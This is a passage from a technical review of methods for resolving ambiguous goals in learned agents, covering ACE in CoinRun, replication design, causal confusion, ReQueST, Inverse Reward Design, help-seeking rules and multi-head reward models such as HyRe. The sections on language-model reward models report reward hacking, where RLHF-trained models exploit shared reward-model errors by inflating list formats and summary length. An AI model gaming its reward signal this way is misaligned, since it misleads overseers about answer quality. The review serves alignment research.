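Daniels and colleagues published the fullest account of ACE, but they are not outsiders. Four of the six authors (Daniels, Armstrong, Maranhão and Gorman) also wrote the 2023 CoinRun paper, and Aligned AI paid for part of the ACE work. None of the ACE paper's experiments, including those in the appendices, uses CoinRun or any reinforcement-learning agent.

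The paper helps a future replication mainly by giving a loss function, learning rates, batch sizes and loss weights, so an outsider can now build a reward classifier with a version of ACE. They would still have to guess at some choices, such as whether ACE should select equal numbers of each kind of disagreement or pool them. Daniels and colleagues found that this choice matters a good deal. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right for 50 steps will probably touch more coins than end walls, which favours pooling.

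The paper is also a second test of DivDis and D-BAT, this time by the developers of a competing method. D-BAT may have been at a disadvantage, because it needs a separate network for each hypothesis and Daniels and colleagues trained each network with half the batch size and for half as many epochs. Their ranking of the three methods therefore needs an outside check. Their finding that DivDis does best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1 is better supported, because Benoit and colleagues had already found the same with the original code.

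### One score per agent

Armstrong and colleagues report a single success rate for each agent and do not say how many times they trained it. With 50,000 test levels, the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points, so the main uncertainty is how much the rate varies between training runs.

Suppose that researchers train an agent S times and test each copy on n levels. If p is the average success rate and σ is the standard deviation between training runs, the standard error of the average is

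$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

If σ is 5 points, testing one agent on 50,000 levels gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Testing five agents on 1,000 levels each lowers the standard error to 2.3 points, with a tenth as much testing in total.

Nobody has published σ for this experiment. If it were about 4.4 points, the gap between one ACE agent and one standard agent would be only two standard deviations. The gap would be more reliable if the ACE agent began as a copy of that standard agent, because both would then share any random variation from the first 200 million steps. In image experiments, the spread between diversification runs varies from under one point to nearly 20.

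An average could also obscure the most important variation between runs. ACE might produce a coin hypothesis in some runs and two versions of "go right" in others, leaving the person no useful choice. At the usual 5% level, one successful run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, and ten successes in ten runs would lower that limit to 26%. A replication should therefore report each run separately, including whether either hypothesis was about the coin.

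### Designing a decisive replication

A good replication would start with about ten standard agents, each trained from a different random seed. At the speed that Langosco and colleagues reported, this takes about 300 hours on one graphics processor. Each agent would then continue for 100,000 steps on levels with the coin moved, in several copies that differ only in their reward:

- the coin hypothesis from ACE, as in the original experiment
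- the hypothesis that the person rejected
- the game's true reward
- the better of two reward heads trained with DivDis
- the better of two reward models trained with D-BAT

At the same speed, a 100,000-step continuation takes less than a minute, so the comparisons missing from the 2023 paper would add very little to the time needed to train the base agents, not counting the time to train the reward models and test the results.

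The copy trained on the rejected hypothesis is needed to separate the effects of the ACE agent's two advantages over the standard agent, which were a new reward and practice on levels with the coin moved. If the copy scores about 59%, practice made little difference and the new reward accounts for the gain. If it scores 65%, practice accounts for about half of the gain. The "prudent" agent can't be used to separate the two effects, because the coin hypothesis was half of its reward.

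Training agents on the true reward for 100,000 steps shows how many coins agents can collect with that much training. If they also collect about 72%, ACE's hypothesis is about as useful as the true reward, and its agents miss coins because they lack skill. If they collect 90%, the hypothesis is flawed.

D-BAT will probably do badly here, because the two goals conflict on so few steps. DivDis may come closer to ACE than you would expect from a method that usually works best at a mix rate of 0.5. Suppose each goal gives a reward on 50 of the 2,500 unlabelled steps, and never on the same step. Two independent heads that each reward 2% of steps would disagree on 3.92% of them, very close to the 4% on which the goals differ. The correct pair of heads has a mutual information of about 0.0004 nats, compared with 0.098 for two identical heads, so the DivDis loss clearly favours the correct pair.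 But a batch of 64 steps would contain only two or three rewarded ones, which makes the mutual information estimate very noisy. If DivDis matched ACE anyway, the CoinRun result would be evidence for diversification in general, but little evidence for ACE in particular.

The exploration data need to vary too. A replication could compare Aligned AI's short rightward runs with random wandering, longer runs, and starting points in the middle of a level, and could also change the number of levels. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a reason to put variety first, though it studies a related family of methods, which look for features that predict the label in every environment. In its synthetic tests, making the environments more different from one another improved feature selection more than any other change. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 also helped, but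 less so once the environments were diverse. By analogy, 50 varied explorations might help more than 500 rightward ones, though nobody has tested this with reward hypotheses.

Researchers should try each exploration policy with at least two networks, because the best network can depend on the unlabelled data. One useful pair is a separate network that takes the game's frames as input and reward heads attached to the agent's own features. Trinh and colleagues found that methods based on the agent's internal state triggered requests for help only after the agent had made a mistake. If that state doesn't represent the coin, reward heads attached to it should fail.

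The test levels also need to change, since an agent that always goes right collects more than half of the coins on the current ones. Brown and Young used a better design. They put two objects in a maze, ran 100 episodes for each pair, and counted how often the agent reached each object first or reached neither within 200 steps. The agent's preferences were fairly consistent, since scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs. A similar CoinRun test would start the character in the middle of a level, with the coin to its left and the end wall to its right, so that an agent that always goes right would score zero. Agents have little practice at running left, so the results of the copies trained on the true reward would indicate how much of any failure comes from a lack of skill at running left.

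Finally, the replication should fix its settings on CoinRun and then use them unchanged in the other games where Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure, such as the maze with the cheese in the corner. These runs would test Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that ACE should solve many of these problems. They would also show how much knowing the two goals in advance had helped in CoinRun.

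## Choosing among candidate goals by acting or asking

In Aligned AI's experiment, a person chose between two reward hypotheses once, before the agent's final training. Other researchers have tried different ways of handling uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, in tasks where each action affects what comes next. An agent can test its hypotheses to see which earns more reward, ask a person questions, avoid whatever it is unsure about, or hand control to a supervisor. None of the four designs below trains its hypotheses to disagree, so the differences between hypotheses have to come from another source.

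### Causal confusion: the brake light that seems to cause braking

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car whose camera also films the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can learn to brake only when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver's actions very well but ignores a pedestrian in the road.

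Here the expert's actions create the correlation, because each action leaves a trace in the next observation, whereas the huskies stood on snow because of where people took the photographs. The correlation holds while the expert drives but fails once the network takes over. In earlier driving experiments that de Haan and colleagues cite, a network that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that did not. When it drove the car, it scored about half as well on distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

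Their method treats an observation X as a list of n variables. A hypothesis is a claim about which of these variables influence the expert, written as a string G of n zeros and ones, so there are $2^n$ hypotheses. One network f represents all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G])$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets every excluded variable to zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish an excluded variable from one that happens to be zero. Each training step draws G at random, and the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from any subset of the variables. The method needs no penalty on agreement, because a policy without access to the brake light has to use other variables.

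The researchers narrow down the hypotheses in one of two ways. In the first, the agent plays a whole episode with one G and records the total reward. A linear regression on these totals gives each variable a weight, and variables with high weights appear more often in later trials. With 30 variables there are about a billion hypotheses, but the regression only has to estimate about 30 weights.

The second way uses an expert instead of rewards. The agent plays with a mixture of its policies, and the researchers select the states where the policies disagree most. The expert says what to do in those states, and the regression favours hypotheses that predict the expert's answers. Labelling the images on which DivDis's heads disagree saves effort in the same way.

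De Haan and colleagues tested both ways on control tasks and Atari games, with the previous action added to the observation. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the next one. One of the two real causes carried only 0.38 bits, so choosing the most predictive variables would not have worked.

Within tens of episodes, trying out policies produced an agent that performed nearly as well as one without the added variable, both in MountainCar and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A competing method that repeatedly compares the learner's behaviour with the expert's needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. Expert queries also helped after a few questions, whereas DAgger, a standard method in which the expert keeps labelling the states the learner visits, needed hundreds of labels for MountainCar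 and tens of thousands for Hopper.

In the Atari games, trying policies worked but querying an expert did not. The researchers think that agreeing with an expert's actions is an imperfect stand-in for earning reward. Knowing which button an expert would press in one frame may reveal little about the goal. In the ACE experiment, by contrast, the person said directly which situation deserved a reward.

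The method also needs each variable to stand for one thing. Mixing MountainCar's variables with a random rotation lowered the score after 30 trial episodes from −137 to −145, and the score after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165. Images do not come as a list of variables, so for the Atari games the researchers first trained a network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these environments were simplified and had a deliberately added distraction. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) presents a later robot-learning method that searches for the causes inside the robot's network and does not need separated variables. But the method cannot try every combination, because its image encoder produces 153,600 numbers.

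In CoinRun, the trial method would need the true reward on levels where the coin has been moved, which Aligned AI's agent lacked. A researcher could still query an expert by pausing the game when the coin is to the character's left and asking a good player which way to go.

### ReQueST: questions about imagined behaviour

Waiting for an agent to run into an informative situation can be slow, and some situations are too dangerous to visit. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had the agent imagine them instead. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a world model that generates starting states and predicts what each action will do. Four reward networks, which differ only in their random seed, then classify each step as good, unsafe or neutral. To find a question for the user, the method searches for an imagined path τ that maximizes

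$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where J measures how informative the path would be, p(τ) is its probability under the world model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. The user labels the steps, the four networks train on the answers, and the search starts again.

One version of J measures how far each network's prediction is from the average of the four. This disagreement is zero if all four agree, and log 2, or about 0.69, if two predict with certainty that a step is good and two that it is unsafe. Three other versions select for the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward, and paths unlike any the user has already labelled.

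The clearest experiment was a navigation task in a square with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right, close to the trap, during the test. Agents that asked about states they reached by moving around the training environment rarely went near the trap. They did not learn to recognize any unsafe states and failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

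Reddy and colleagues designed this task to check that the idea worked, so the size of the gap isn't surprising. A program simulated the user, the researchers wrote the rules of movement by hand, and with λ set to zero the method could ask about any point in the square. When the test started in the same place as training, ReQueST did about as well as the simpler methods or worse.

The four networks differ only in their seed, and Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found that such ensembles rely on one simple feature. In CoinRun, all four might learn "reach the wall", and a search for disagreement would then find nothing to ask about. The search for high predicted reward does not have this weakness. In the navigation task, the starting demonstrations moved up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The first questions from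 this search were therefore about the far corner, and the user's answers corrected the mistake.

A similar question in CoinRun would show the character at the wall with no coin there. But a world model trained only on ordinary levels would have no examples of this, so it might generate a coin beside every wall. ReQueST would probably still need unlabelled levels with the coin moved, or a λ low enough for it to generate unfamiliar scenes.

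Real people later replaced the simulated user. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to eat three apples on a platform without falling off. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the world model. Feedback on imagined clips took 10 hours, and the agent's performance levelled off after about 250 clips.

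The finished agent ate two apples on average. A standard agent with the true reward ate all three, but it fell off more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes by the contractors.

The people rated how good each moment was by drawing a curve, based mainly on the distance to the nearest apple. When they used only the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed an apple being eaten. Rewarded steps are just as rare in CoinRun exploration, so a person who could mark progress towards the coin might give a reward model much more to learn from.

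However, Rahtz and colleagues chose their questions only by high and low predicted reward, not by disagreement within an ensemble. Their test with real people is therefore evidence for using imagined questions, but not for keeping several reward hypotheses.

### Inverse Reward Design: planning around the doubt

An agent can also act without settling on one goal, by choosing actions that are acceptable under every plausible goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward function written by a designer. Designers usually have particular environments in mind, so the method treats the stated reward as evidence about what they want only in those environments.

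The rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass squares on a path. If $w^*$ are the true weights, $\tilde{w}$ the stated ones and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment, the model assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here ξ is a path an agent would take in training if it followed the stated reward, φ(ξ) counts the features along it, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Designers are therefore likely to state rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a probability distribution over the true weights.

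In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target while preferring dirt to grass. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. Every training path has a lava count of zero, so the true weight for lava is always multiplied by zero. The stated reward therefore gives no information about that weight, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

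The robot then draws a sample of possible weights $w_i$ and picks the path with the highest value of

$$\sum_t \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(s_t)$$

Inverse Reward Design samples rewards that the designer might have meant, and its robot plans as if the worst of them applied at each step. This robot reliably avoided lava when each kind of terrain had its own feature, while a robot that took the stated reward literally went straight across. The first robot also avoided lava when it saw only 50 raw numbers per square, with no lava feature. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier labelled some lava squares as targets.

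In another version of the task, two sensors always agree in training (complete correlation), but in the test some squares look like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Say a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. Averaging the two hypotheses, as ACE's prudent agent does, gives these squares a value of 0.4, so a nearby one may look worth visiting. If the robot uses the worst case instead, their value is −0.2, and it goes to the target that both sensors recognize.

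The same caution would leave an agent in CoinRun with no reason to act. When the character touches a coin away from the wall, the wall hypothesis gives no reward, and when it reaches a wall with no coin, the coin hypothesis gives none. The worst case is therefore zero at every step. Taking the minimum over the whole path would work better, because going to the wall and then back for the coin earns 1 under both hypotheses. In the lava experiments, though, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step minimum much more robust. It can work with an incomplete sample, since each kind of terrain needs only one sampled reward that scores it as bad.

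One acknowledged limit is that the robot would also avoid unexpected good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Other limits are that the rewards must be weighted sums of the available features, and that the inference requires solving planning problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies similar caution to rewards learned from demonstrations. In its example, one tile on a short cut has an uncertain reward. Planning with the average reward gives the short cut a value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for another route. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the short cut's value to 2.7, and the agent takes the other route.

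Asking the designer can reduce the need for caution. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added questions in which the designer compares reward functions, and it substantially outperformed the original method in test environments. Robots can also ask more specific questions, for example when a demonstration leaves it unclear whether to keep away from a laptop. The system in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies the unclear features and requests a new demonstration that shows how they matter. Real users gave more informative demonstrations when the system told them which feature was unclear.

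*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same information to choose pairs of behaviours for a person to compare. In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than standard question selection with few questions. *Masked IRL* (2025) instead uses a language model and the user's instructions to work out which parts of the scene matter. Explaining a question to a user requires features that people can name. Armstrong's original challenge ruled out supplying "coin" and "right-hand side" as named features, so these methods address an easier version of the problem.

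### Asking a mentor in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues used an ordinary CoinRun agent with a single policy and no list of possible goals. On levels with the coin moved, a rule determined at each step whether the agent used its own action or one from a supervisor, a second agent trained on such levels. They tested each rule on 1,000 of these levels.

Five of the rules triggered a request when the agent's highest action probability was low, when the probability of the chosen action was low, when the raw score for either of these was low, or when the probabilities were widely spread. Each threshold was a percentile of the values ordinarily seen, so a threshold at the 20th percentile led to requests on about 20% of steps.

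Two more rules used an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD, which learns the smallest sphere that encloses its training examples and flags anything far from the centre. One rule applied the detector to the screen and the other to the agent's internal representation of the screen.

The agent collected more coins with any of the seven rules than it did without help. The five rules based on action probabilities performed about equally well. The detector that used the internal representation did better, while the one that used the screen did only slightly better than the action-based rules, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat the action-based rules and roughly matched the detectors.

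The action-based rules failed because they measure the agent's uncertainty about which action to take rather than about the goal. Suppose the agent gives "right" a probability of 0.95 on open ground. If its network has learned to ignore the coin, that probability stays at about 0.95 when a coin appears in the middle of the level. The agent becomes unsure only at the far wall, where training levels always ended and this one does not. Most requests came there, after the agent had passed the coin. Random requests come throughout the level, so some come before the agent passes the coin, when the supervisor can still steer it there.

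To find out how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules on the test levels, which would not be possible in real use. Both did far better than the other rules, and better than the supervisor playing alone. The rule given the screen image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the agent's internal representation requested it on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without. It seems to have learned to request help near ledges, where many of the coins were.

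Disagreement between two reward hypotheses could provide the missing signal for when to ask for help. If one hypothesis rewards reaching the coin and the other rewards reaching the wall, they disagree when the character reaches a coin in mid-level, regardless of how certain the policy is about its next move. Neither Trinh's group nor Aligned AI tested an agent that asks for help on this basis.

Random requests for help also did well in a much larger comparison. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, and no method was best in more than three. When they trained rules directly on the test conditions, adding the raw observation as an input improved results in 15 of the 19 environments. CoinRun was one of the environments, but the agent trained on easy levels and was tested on hard ones, so it needed help with skill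 and not with its goal.

Training can also improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested language-model agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information, and found that they often failed to notice the ambiguity or act on it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded useful questions and penalized poor ones made them better at asking and at completing tasks, including kinds of tasks they had not trained on. To give such a reward, though, designers have to know which questions are useful. In CoinRun, they would already have to know that the coin can be somewhere other than at the wall.

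### What each method costs

The methods differ in how much human effort they take, what knowledge of the environment they require, and whether the agent acts on a wrong goal while choosing.

| Method | Effort in the experiments | World model | True reward in the new setting | Risk from a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Haan and colleagues, trying policies | Tens of episodes | No | Yes, one total per episode | The agent acts on wrong hypotheses |
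| De Haan and colleagues, expert queries | About 20 answers in one MountainCar test | No | No | The agent runs a mixture of policies to find questions |
| ReQueST, as used by Rahtz and colleagues | 160 hours of exploration, 10 hours of feedback | Yes, learned | No, people judge imagined clips | Mostly confined to imagined behaviour |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | No questions | Yes, known in advance | No | Low if the true reward is among the candidates |
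| Trinh and colleagues | Requests on every new level | No | No, but the supervisor had trained with it | The agent acts on its proxy between requests |

Most of the work in ReQueST goes into the world model, but people could reuse it to teach the agent other tasks in the same environment. The mentor has to keep answering requests because the agent doesn't learn from the answers. If the agent makes requests on 10% of steps, the mentor must give 20 answers in every 200-step level.

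Trying out goals carries little risk in a game, where the worst result is a lost level. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that learning by trial and error is safe only if no mistake is irreparable, and that high-stakes systems should have a supervisor they can ask. A car that tests the hypothesis "brake only when the brake light is on" may crash on its first trial. Expert queries reduce this danger only if someone can collect the questions safely, for example in a simulator.

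People who control where an episode starts may need neither rewards nor an expert's answers. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to find variables that do not influence the expert, then hide those variables from the learner. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a real cause of the expert's actions. Like de Haan's group, they need observations already divided into separate variables. They tested the method on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a robot arm to a target.

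## Reward models with several heads for language models

Developers of language models also learn reward functions from human judgements, and many different reward functions can fit the same judgements. They have tried ensembles and shared networks with several heads, usually to stop a language model from exploiting the mistakes of a single reward model. Some newer methods also use a few labels to decide which heads to trust.

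### From comparisons to a reward

A person reads a prompt x and two answers, and picks the better one. A reward model r gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ is

$$p(y_2 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1))}}$$

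If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. This causes a problem when several models are combined by taking their lowest score, because a model that happens to score everything ten points lower will nearly always supply the lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

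Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model is the policy π, and training changes it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training and λ sets the penalty for drifting away from it.

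### Models that agree until training moves the answers

Eisenstein, D'Amour and Heller, who had all worked on the earlier underspecification paper, tested with their colleagues whether reward models are also underspecified. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. The 25 models of the largest size correctly predicted 71.4% of held-out human choices between summaries on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

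When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 newly written answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, at every size. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement because it moved the language model towards answers unlike the ones people had compared.

Combining five reward models improved best-of-n selection. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting model 85.3% of the time when a single model was used for selection, 87.3% with five models that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs. A network with several heads has only one pretraining run, so it lacks the variety that comes from different pretraining runs, which was the more useful kind.

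The ensembles still rewarded some strange patterns in the output. About 8% of answers in the human data for a helpful assistant used a particular list format, but about 50% did after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. In another task, summaries doubled in length, and in a third, training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers. All five members of each ensemble gave higher rewards to these changes.

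The list habit differs from the husky-and-snow problem because the format did not predict the labels. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy began producing answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise warns that ensembles have no additional information about such answers. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE use unlabelled examples to try to provide some.

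### Why averaging leaves shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can do. Suppose J reward models or other automatic judges make errors of equal variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

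Four judges cut the variance to a quarter if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but extra judges don't reduce it if the errors are identical (ρ = 1). Dividing σ² by the variance of the panel's average gives J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), the number of independent judges that would have the same variance as the panel.

In one of their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true equivalent for the four may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes make all four appear to share an error.

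Disagreement between the judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can tell these cases apart without further assumptions. Telling them apart requires outside evidence of quality, such as a human label or an exact check of the answer.

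They also tested five judges on school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the judges picked one. Averaging the five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. A single judge did 2.8 percentage points worse on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the plain average.

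### One encoder, several heads

Several full reward models take a lot of memory. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, replaced them with one shared encoder, the part of the network that turns a prompt and answer into features, and three linear heads. Each head $\mathcal{H}_i$ computes a weighted sum of the features $\mathcal{F}(x)$, where x now stands for the prompt and answer together. The reward is the lowest of the three scores:

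$$\hat r(x) = \min_i \mathcal{H}_i(\mathcal{F}(x))$$

An answer therefore has to score well on every head, much as the robot in Inverse Reward Design had to do well under whichever sampled reward function scored it lowest.

The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model against either a single reward model, three separate ones, or the three-headed one. A 6.7-billion-parameter model judged the results. The three heads protected against over-optimization about as well as three separate models did, with one pass through the comparison data instead of three. But the judge came from the same model family, so the evaluation would not have revealed an error that it shared with the reward models.

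*UMM-RM* (2025), however, reports that an earlier study found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than linear heads. LoRA trains small sets of extra weights inside the network's layers, so each ensemble member can change the features as well as how it combines them.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including separate heads on a frozen network and LoRA ensembles. Methods scored higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident mistakes. No method scored best in every case. The separate heads did much better on a network already tuned as a reward model than on a general-purpose one, where LoRA ensembles beat them. This fits the evidence from CoinRun, where the agent's own features might not represent the coin, so an extra head could not detect it. The result applies less directly to Ahmed and colleagues' design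 because their encoder was not frozen.

*RewardUQ* covers networks with up to 32 billion parameters but deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning. It shows which methods give reliable uncertainty estimates on a fixed set of comparisons, but a policy trained on their rewards might still find answers for which those rewards are wrong but their estimated uncertainty is low.

### HyRe: adjusting the heads to a person

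People also disagree. One user may want a short answer where another wants every detail, and a single reward model trained on both preferences will blend them. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) presents HyRe, a method that keeps many heads and uses a few labels to set the weight of each.

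HyRe starts from an existing reward model and attaches 100 small heads. On a model with 2 billion parameters, they add only 550,000, or 0.03%. Each head's score is the sum of two parts:

$$f_k(z) = f_k^{\text{fixed}}(z) + f_k^{\text{learned}}(z)$$

where z is the shared network's representation of the prompt and answer. The fixed part is a small random network that never changes. Training adjusts the learned part until the sum fits the human comparisons.

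Suppose one head's fixed random part favours the worse of two answers by 2 points. Its learned part must then favour the better answer by more than 2 points. Another head has a different random part, so it needs a different correction. The heads mostly agree on familiar answers, where the corrections succeed, but they can differ on unfamiliar ones, where nothing forces each correction to offset its random part.

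When a new user or task arrives, HyRe counts how many labelled comparisons each head gets wrong. If $L_k$ is that count for head k, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

Each additional mistake therefore divides a head's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7. The final reward is the weighted average of the heads' scores. This requires no further training, and computing the weights takes one pass through the network.

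Take two heads, A and B, and a user who likes short answers. The user labels three comparisons. Both heads get the first right, but only A gets the second and third right:

| After comparison | Mistakes by A | Mistakes by B | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

On a new pair, A scores the short answer 1 point higher, and B scores the long one 3 points higher. The long answer wins by 1 point with equal weights, but the short answer wins by about 0.52 points with the new weights (0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 3).

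HyRe counts each head's mistakes rather than measuring the size of its errors. On one set of comparisons about questions a model should refuse to answer, counting mistakes reached 71.3% accuracy with ten labels, while using error size reached 62.3%. If the penalty for an error has no upper limit, a single mislabelled example can almost eliminate a good head.

### What one to five examples buy

The main test was RewardBench, a suite of 27 datasets on chat, safety and reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent. Examples are counted per dataset, so five examples means 135 labels in total. The last column shows the accuracy of the best single head, chosen using the test answers.

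| Starting reward model | Unadapted | Equal weights | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 91.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 96.4 |

Lee, Williams and colleagues say that one to five examples are enough to beat the best reward models of these sizes. For the stronger 2-billion-parameter model, one example gave a worse result than leaving the model unchanged, and five only just matched it. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from the first example, but only by 0.3 points. The gains are larger on some individual datasets. On questions a model should refuse, the score rose from 58.6% with equal weights to 60.8% with one example and 69.1% with five.

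The paper reports a 20% improvement in accuracy across 32 datasets, each representing a different kind of preference. Ten of the datasets represent individual users, but these users are synthetic personas, including a one-year-old boy. The results for these ten are therefore stronger evidence that the method can adjust to a consistent set of labels than that it can adjust to real people's preferences.

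The best-head column shows that the ensembles contained better hypotheses than ten labels could identify, which is not surprising with 100 heads. Under the bound from the DivDis paper, finding the best head with 95% confidence could take about 6,600 random labels if it led the next by 5 percentage points. HyRe avoids this problem by blending heads instead of picking one. After 20 labels, its weights were spread over the equivalent of 43 heads on average, and a version that put nearly all the weight on one head did slightly worse.

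Blending is less suitable when one hypothesis is simply wrong. With two reward hypotheses in CoinRun and one human answer, HyRe's rule would give a weight of 0.73 to getting the coin and 0.27 to going right, so the agent would still have a reason to visit the wall before taking the coin.

### Random functions instead of a penalty

Yoonho Lee is the first author of both the HyRe and DivDis papers, but the two methods make their heads diverse in different ways. DivDis penalizes dependence between heads on unlabelled data. HyRe relies on fixed random functions, so it needs neither a penalty nor unlabelled data. Lee, Williams and colleagues report that in early experiments explicit penalties could outweigh the labels and produce heads that were diverse but inaccurate. They also describe DivDis as maximizing mutual information between heads, which is probably a mistake, since DivDis minimizes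 it.

HyRe uses no unlabelled data, so it does not have to deal with the mix rate, but nothing directs its heads towards the ambiguity that matters. The paper acknowledges that it has no general guarantee against all the heads learning the same function. Eisenstein and colleagues had already warned that epistemic neural networks, a closely related approach, might produce predictions that all extrapolate wrongly in the same way, as ordinary ensembles do.

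In one of HyRe's toy experiments, the features were almost completely correlated during training. Each training input was a list of five numbers, all positive in one class and all negative in the other, so any of the five could predict the label. In the test data, the signs varied independently and a random linear boundary determined the classes. HyRe beat fine-tuning when labels were scarce. But the five numbers were equally easy to use, so the experiment leaves out the simplicity bias that leads models to rely on a wall or a snowy background.

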